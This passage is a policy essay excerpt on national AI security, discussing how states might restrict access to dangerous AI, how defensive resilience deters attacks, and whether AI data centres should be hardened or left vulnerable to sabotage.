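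A state that already has dangerous AI has to limit access within its own government. It could restrict the most capable models to a few supervised facilities, require two separate agencies to approve any offensive use, and keep test systems physically disconnected from the internet. A ruler who fears coups may welcome some of these rules, since they also stop his security services from using AI against him. But he might resist independent safety inspectors, because they would have enough knowledge and authority to threaten him.

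Defences also help to deter deliberate attacks by reducing the attacker's expected gain. If better hospitals, vaccines and backup power cut the ruler's expected gain from 10 to 5, he will attack only if he believes the added risk of ruin is below 5 percent, instead of below 10. The defences also limit the damage if he attacks anyway.

Building such defences is difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that new pathogens spread faster than researchers can develop treatments, and that power and water systems may run for years on software with known flaws because their operators can't easily shut them down. Defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting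 Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, partly by preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons.

Defence and the sabotage proposal conflict over whether AI infrastructure should be vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and protect its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to destroy it in a first strike, which would make an attack less attractive to a frightened ruler. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable, because a rival who can no longer sabotage a project may assume the worst about it. Which policy is safer depends partly on what a foreign ruler's aides would tell him about a newly fortified data centre.
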